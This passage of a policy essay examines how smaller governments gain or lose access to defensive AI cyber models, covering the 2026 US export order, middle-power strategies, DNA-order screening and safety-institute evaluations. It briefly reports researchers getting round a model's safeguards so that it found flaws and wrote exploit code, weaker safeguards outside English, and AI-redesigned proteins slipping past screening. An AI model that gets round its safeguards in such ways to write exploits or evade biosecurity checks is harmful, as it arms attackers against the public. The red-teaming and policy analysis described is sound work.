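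ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after the offer. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this delay with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ENISA had within about a week of its release. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to have access to such tools, and in August the Commission gained powers to enforce its rules on the most capable models. The Commission has not said whether this pressure led to the agreement.

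Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not receive the newer version, Mythos 5.1. Testing the model is also different from using it to search Europe's hospitals for flaws. The Commission and ENISA are working on a general plan for access to advanced models, which includes a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

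The EU could bargain because it has about 450 million consumers and can fine AI companies. A small country's finance ministry can do little if a developer turns it down.

### What would keep a small team out

A five-person national response team could probably meet the formal rules for Anthropic's basic defensive tier. It would have to prove its identity and use secure login devices, which are cheap. The tier for attack testing would be harder to reach, because a team that has never tested a network professionally has no past report to show, and certificates cost money.

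Running the models is expensive too. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* lists both models at $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $50 per million written. At those prices, a search that read 300 million tokens of code and wrote 20 million would cost $4,000. A government that wanted to examine dozens of programs would need to budget for it or find a donor.

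Some governments may also object to the data rules. When Anthropic launched the two models, it required customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, even if an earlier agreement had barred it from keeping any, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026). A response team bound by a secrecy law might be unable to accept that.

A shortage of staff is probably a bigger obstacle than any of these rules. allAfrica's *Cybersecurity Is the Infrastructure Africa Is Forgetting to Build* (2026) cites a 2026 INTERPOL assessment in which 94% of the African agencies surveyed said they had too few digital forensics tools, and 78% reported limited budgets and too few specialists. Only 22% of forensics units said they had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats. These are mainly police units, so the figures may not describe the teams that protect government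 networks, but both recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

The shortage varies widely between countries. The same article gives estimates of about 57,000 cybersecurity professionals in South Africa and 8,000 in Nigeria. That is roughly one for every 1,100 people in South Africa and one for every 28,000 in Nigeria. A single programme for all of Africa could therefore suit one of these countries and be useless to the other.

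*Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (Anthropic, 2026) concedes that Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and announces a programme that sends engineers as well as models to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport. A grid operator with two IT staff would get more from a visiting engineer than from an account for using the models, but it would still need someone to continue the work after the engineer left.

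### The American order of June 2026

A country that has obtained access can still lose it because of a decision by the American government. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to selected Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then got round some of Fable 5's safeguards, prompting it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The American government acted after learning of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

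| Date in 2026 | What happened | What foreign users could use |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Fable 5, and Mythos 5 if Anthropic had selected them |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department required a licence for any foreigner's access, and Anthropic suspended both models | Neither |
| 26 June | The department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5 | Neither, unless they worked for an exempted organisation or for Anthropic |
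| 30 June | The department lifted the controls | Neither yet |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide | Fable 5 |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirmed ENISA's access | Fable 5, and Mythos 5 for ENISA |

The exemption of 26 June covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign defenders had to wait longer. Anthropic said in a brief notice on 1 July that access to both models was restored, but it had still been discussing its international partners with the government the day before. Techzine reports that Mythos 5 stayed with approved American organisations after the controls ended. It is unclear when each foreign partner regained access to Mythos 5.

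*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, could still use Mythos Preview, an older model, while ENISA was cut off. ENISA probably lost an offer of access rather than access it already had, because it was still negotiating terms at the start of the month.

The immediate damage was probably small, because both models were only three days old when the order arrived and few hospitals or ministries could have come to rely on them. The same order would do much more harm a year later, after defenders had built their routines around a model.

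The order also restrained nobody, because foreign defenders lost access in June 2026 over something Amazon's researchers had discovered, and no change in the defenders' own behaviour would have restored it. Taiwan and South Korea, by contrast, gave up nuclear weapons work partly because they feared losing American fuel, and they knew what they had to do to keep it. A donor that withdraws help for reasons unrelated to the recipient loses some of its influence, because recipients learn that good conduct does not protect them.

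The order probably didn't keep much from attackers. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result. If the result is right, the counterfactual availability of what the Amazon researchers had extracted was close to 1. The government may have been worried more broadly that someone would find a more powerful way around the safeguards, which Anthropic's tests could not rule out.

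The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of software was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. The order cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but it required a licence for every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

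A recipient therefore cannot easily predict when this might happen again, and a contract with the developer offers little protection, since Anthropic itself received no advance notice of the order. A recipient can also attract suspicion without doing anything hostile. Semafor reports that American officials were concerned about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. A ministry can limit the risk by keeping a second supplier, or an open-weight model that its staff already know how to run. It also keeps the patches it has installed, even if it loses access to the model that found the flaws.

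### Alignment, coordination and capacity

Nine days before the order, Chatham House described two choices for "middle powers", countries with some influence but no leading AI company. They could align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access. Or they could coordinate with each other, sharing warnings, sending response teams across borders and bargaining as a group with AI companies. Chatham House preferred coordination, but accepted that the next big advance was unlikely to come from outside the two superpowers.

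It also warned that geopolitical alignment would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The order soon confirmed this, as American allies lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 along with everybody else. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes attempts at the G7, a group of rich democracies, to negotiate a scheme for "trusted partners". Such a scheme might give its members more dependable access, but it would exclude most weaker states.

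Coordination has limits too. The EU is the most tightly coordinated group of middle powers, and it still waited until September. Countries that pool their warnings and technicians will cope better with attacks, but pooling does not give them a model that none of them has. Pooling can make them a bigger customer, and losing the trust of several countries at once would be costly for a company that sells to all of them.

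Other writers start from what a state can do with the technology. Jili (2026), in *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty*, links access to models like Mythos with institutional capacity. In a September 2026 analysis, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace similarly defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems and so keep control over them. On this view, a state that depends on foreign models can still have some sovereignty if it has people who can judge them, negotiate terms and change supplier.

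The trials of vulnerability warnings support building capacity before supplying tools, since most owners repaired nothing even when told exactly what was wrong. But a government needs years to train and keep good staff, while attackers can use new models as soon as they appear. People also learn by doing the work, so a team that waits until it is ready for a tool may never become ready. A donor could avoid the wait by providing a technician and a modest tool together.

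People who put security first think access should widen slowly. They can point out that a developer can admit more defenders later but cannot undo an attack, and that each new account or contractor gives thieves another possible way in. The leak of Mythos Preview through a supplier shows that the danger is real. Chatham House argues that controls will not fully stop these abilities from spreading, and that shutting out foreign safety institutes leaves governments with less evidence in a crisis. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official now at CSIS, raised a different objection, telling Reuters that the longer American companies lack a system for releasing new models widely, the more likely China is to catch up.

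OpenAI and others favour getting strong models to as many trustworthy defenders as possible. Their case is strongest for abilities that open-weight models already have, so broad access can be right for some models and restriction for others. Neither policy helps a government that has no one to install patches.

### What China and the United Nations offer

A government that finds the American terms unacceptable can download a Chinese open-weight model, which neither the US nor China can then take away. But running a large model requires a server with several expensive chips. A ministry without one would have to rent computing power or use the model through a company's servers, so it would again depend on a supplier, perhaps one that answers to the Chinese government.

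In 2024 China also offered training, announcing an AI capacity-building plan that promised courses for developing countries. In 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, to be based in Shanghai. Both initiatives are mainly about development and governance, but they could still produce engineers who later defend their countries' networks, just as American nuclear training gave people skills they could use beyond reactors.

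Chinese companies have more experience of selling security equipment to weaker states. *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* (Jili 2025) counts sixteen African governments that use Huawei surveillance technology, mostly installed as part of "smart city" projects. A camera network can help police find kidnappers or protest organisers. It also makes the city dependent on the company that maintains it. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (Jani 2026), which draws on research in Kenya, argues that policies pursued in the name of digital sovereignty do not always bring autonomy and can deepen dependence.

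With United Nations funding, recipients might not have to choose between the two powers. In 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a global fund to help developing countries pay for computing power, data and training in AI, with an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion. By comparison, OpenAI pledged $1 billion in credits, access and training for a programme that is starting in the United States. The proposed fund is for AI capacity in general, so a response team would have to compete with schools, farms and clinics for money. Because it would rely on voluntary contributions, it would be as poorly suited to covering yearly costs as the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear security fund.

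The UN also held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Chatham House thought the dialogue could establish shared evidence about AI risks and serve as a basis for cooperation among middle powers, but that global rules would be impossible without the United States and its AI companies. The Trump administration prefers bilateral deals.

### Free tools against biological threats

Defences against AI-enabled biological threats can also be offered as either a file or a service. Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them, and some sequences come from dangerous viruses or toxins. Screening software compares each order with known hazards so that staff can check suspicious customers. This is close to a weakest-link problem, because a buyer refused by one company can try another in a country where nobody screens.

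Two non-profit organisations offer free screening of DNA orders, so cost need not stop a small DNA company from screening. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, in Geneva, distributes the Common Mechanism, a program that companies can download and run on their own computers. This keeps customers' orders private, but an attacker could also download the program and keep altering a sequence until it passed. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, checks orders against a list of hazards on its own servers, using encryption so that it does not see the orders and the companies do not see the list. This keeps the list from attackers and lets SecureDNA control who sends it requests, but it makes the companies dependent on SecureDNA's servers.

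Developers have already had to improve their screening software because of AI. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that they had used AI protein-design tools to redesign dangerous proteins, and that screening programs missed many of the new versions. After developers corrected them, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3% would have been harmful. They withheld the most sensitive data from the paper, but vetted scientists can request it.

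Software that looks for outbreaks carries much less risk of this kind, because knowing that a district has an unexplained fever does not help anyone make a pathogen. The World Health Organization runs a system called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, which collects news and other public reports in many languages and uses AI to pick out possible outbreaks. It is free to governments, and more than 110 countries were using it by late 2025. The danger is that an official who wants to hide an outbreak could use the system to find the journalist or nurse who mentioned it.

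The system also depends on somebody writing the first report. Early in the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak, doctors in Congo apparently mistook infections for malaria, and no program can find a mysterious disease in the news if everyone thinks it is an ordinary one. A laboratory test would have been more useful there. Software is more likely to help where local reports already exist and officials have too many to read.

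### What safety institutes can share

Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Chatham House describes a loose network of these institutes that includes the European Union, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Members can share their methods and results without handing over any model. Britain's institute offers Inspect, a free program for running such tests, and in April it published an evaluation of how Mythos performed in simulated cyberattacks.

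This information would help a donor estimate counterfactual availability, one of the hardest numbers to find in the test for a single transfer. In July, the British and American institutes measured what an attacker could do with Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. If they repeated this measurement for each important open-weight release and shared the results, a donor could see when it no longer made sense to restrict a defensive tool.

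Members can also contribute language expertise that the large developers may lack. In a joint exercise in 2025, institutes tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. Attackers who speak those languages could have noticed the weakness even if the developers had not.

A detailed account of how a tester got a model to attack a power grid would also teach attackers, so institutes might give partners the result and the type of weakness but withhold the exact prompts. Institutes also depend on developers for access to the models. Kenya is in a much weaker position to ask for access than Britain, whose institute was one of the first outside the United States to test Mythos but, according to an insider cited by Techzine, did not receive version 5.1.

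### Measuring whether a country is ready

None of the rankings available to donors measures which countries could use AI defences. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, for example, covers 174 economies and combines measures of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. It is meant to show how well an economy could adopt AI, so a country with fast internet and many graduates can score well even if its hospitals run unpatched software.

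The Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, rates governments' laws, technical bodies, strategies, training and cooperation. Its 2024 edition put 46 countries in the top tier, among them Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania. Countries with a top rating can still need help. According to allAfrica, Kenya's telecommunications networks suffered more than 46,000 attacks that tried to overwhelm them with traffic in the first half of 2025, and criminals used fraudulently issued SIM cards to take about $3.8 million from mobile wallets. Tanzania and Rwanda reported similar patterns. These attacks do not prove that the ratings were wrong, since a country with many mobile payments attracts thieves, and good monitoring finds more attacks.

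INTERPOL's questions about tools, budgets and staff are more useful for choosing a transfer because each answer identifies something a donor could supply. But agencies report on themselves, and one that hopes for aid has a reason to overstate its needs. A donor can check by asking for records of when the agency learned of a few recent flaws in its systems and when it installed each fix. An agency without such records probably needs help keeping track of its systems before it needs a better way to find flaws in them.
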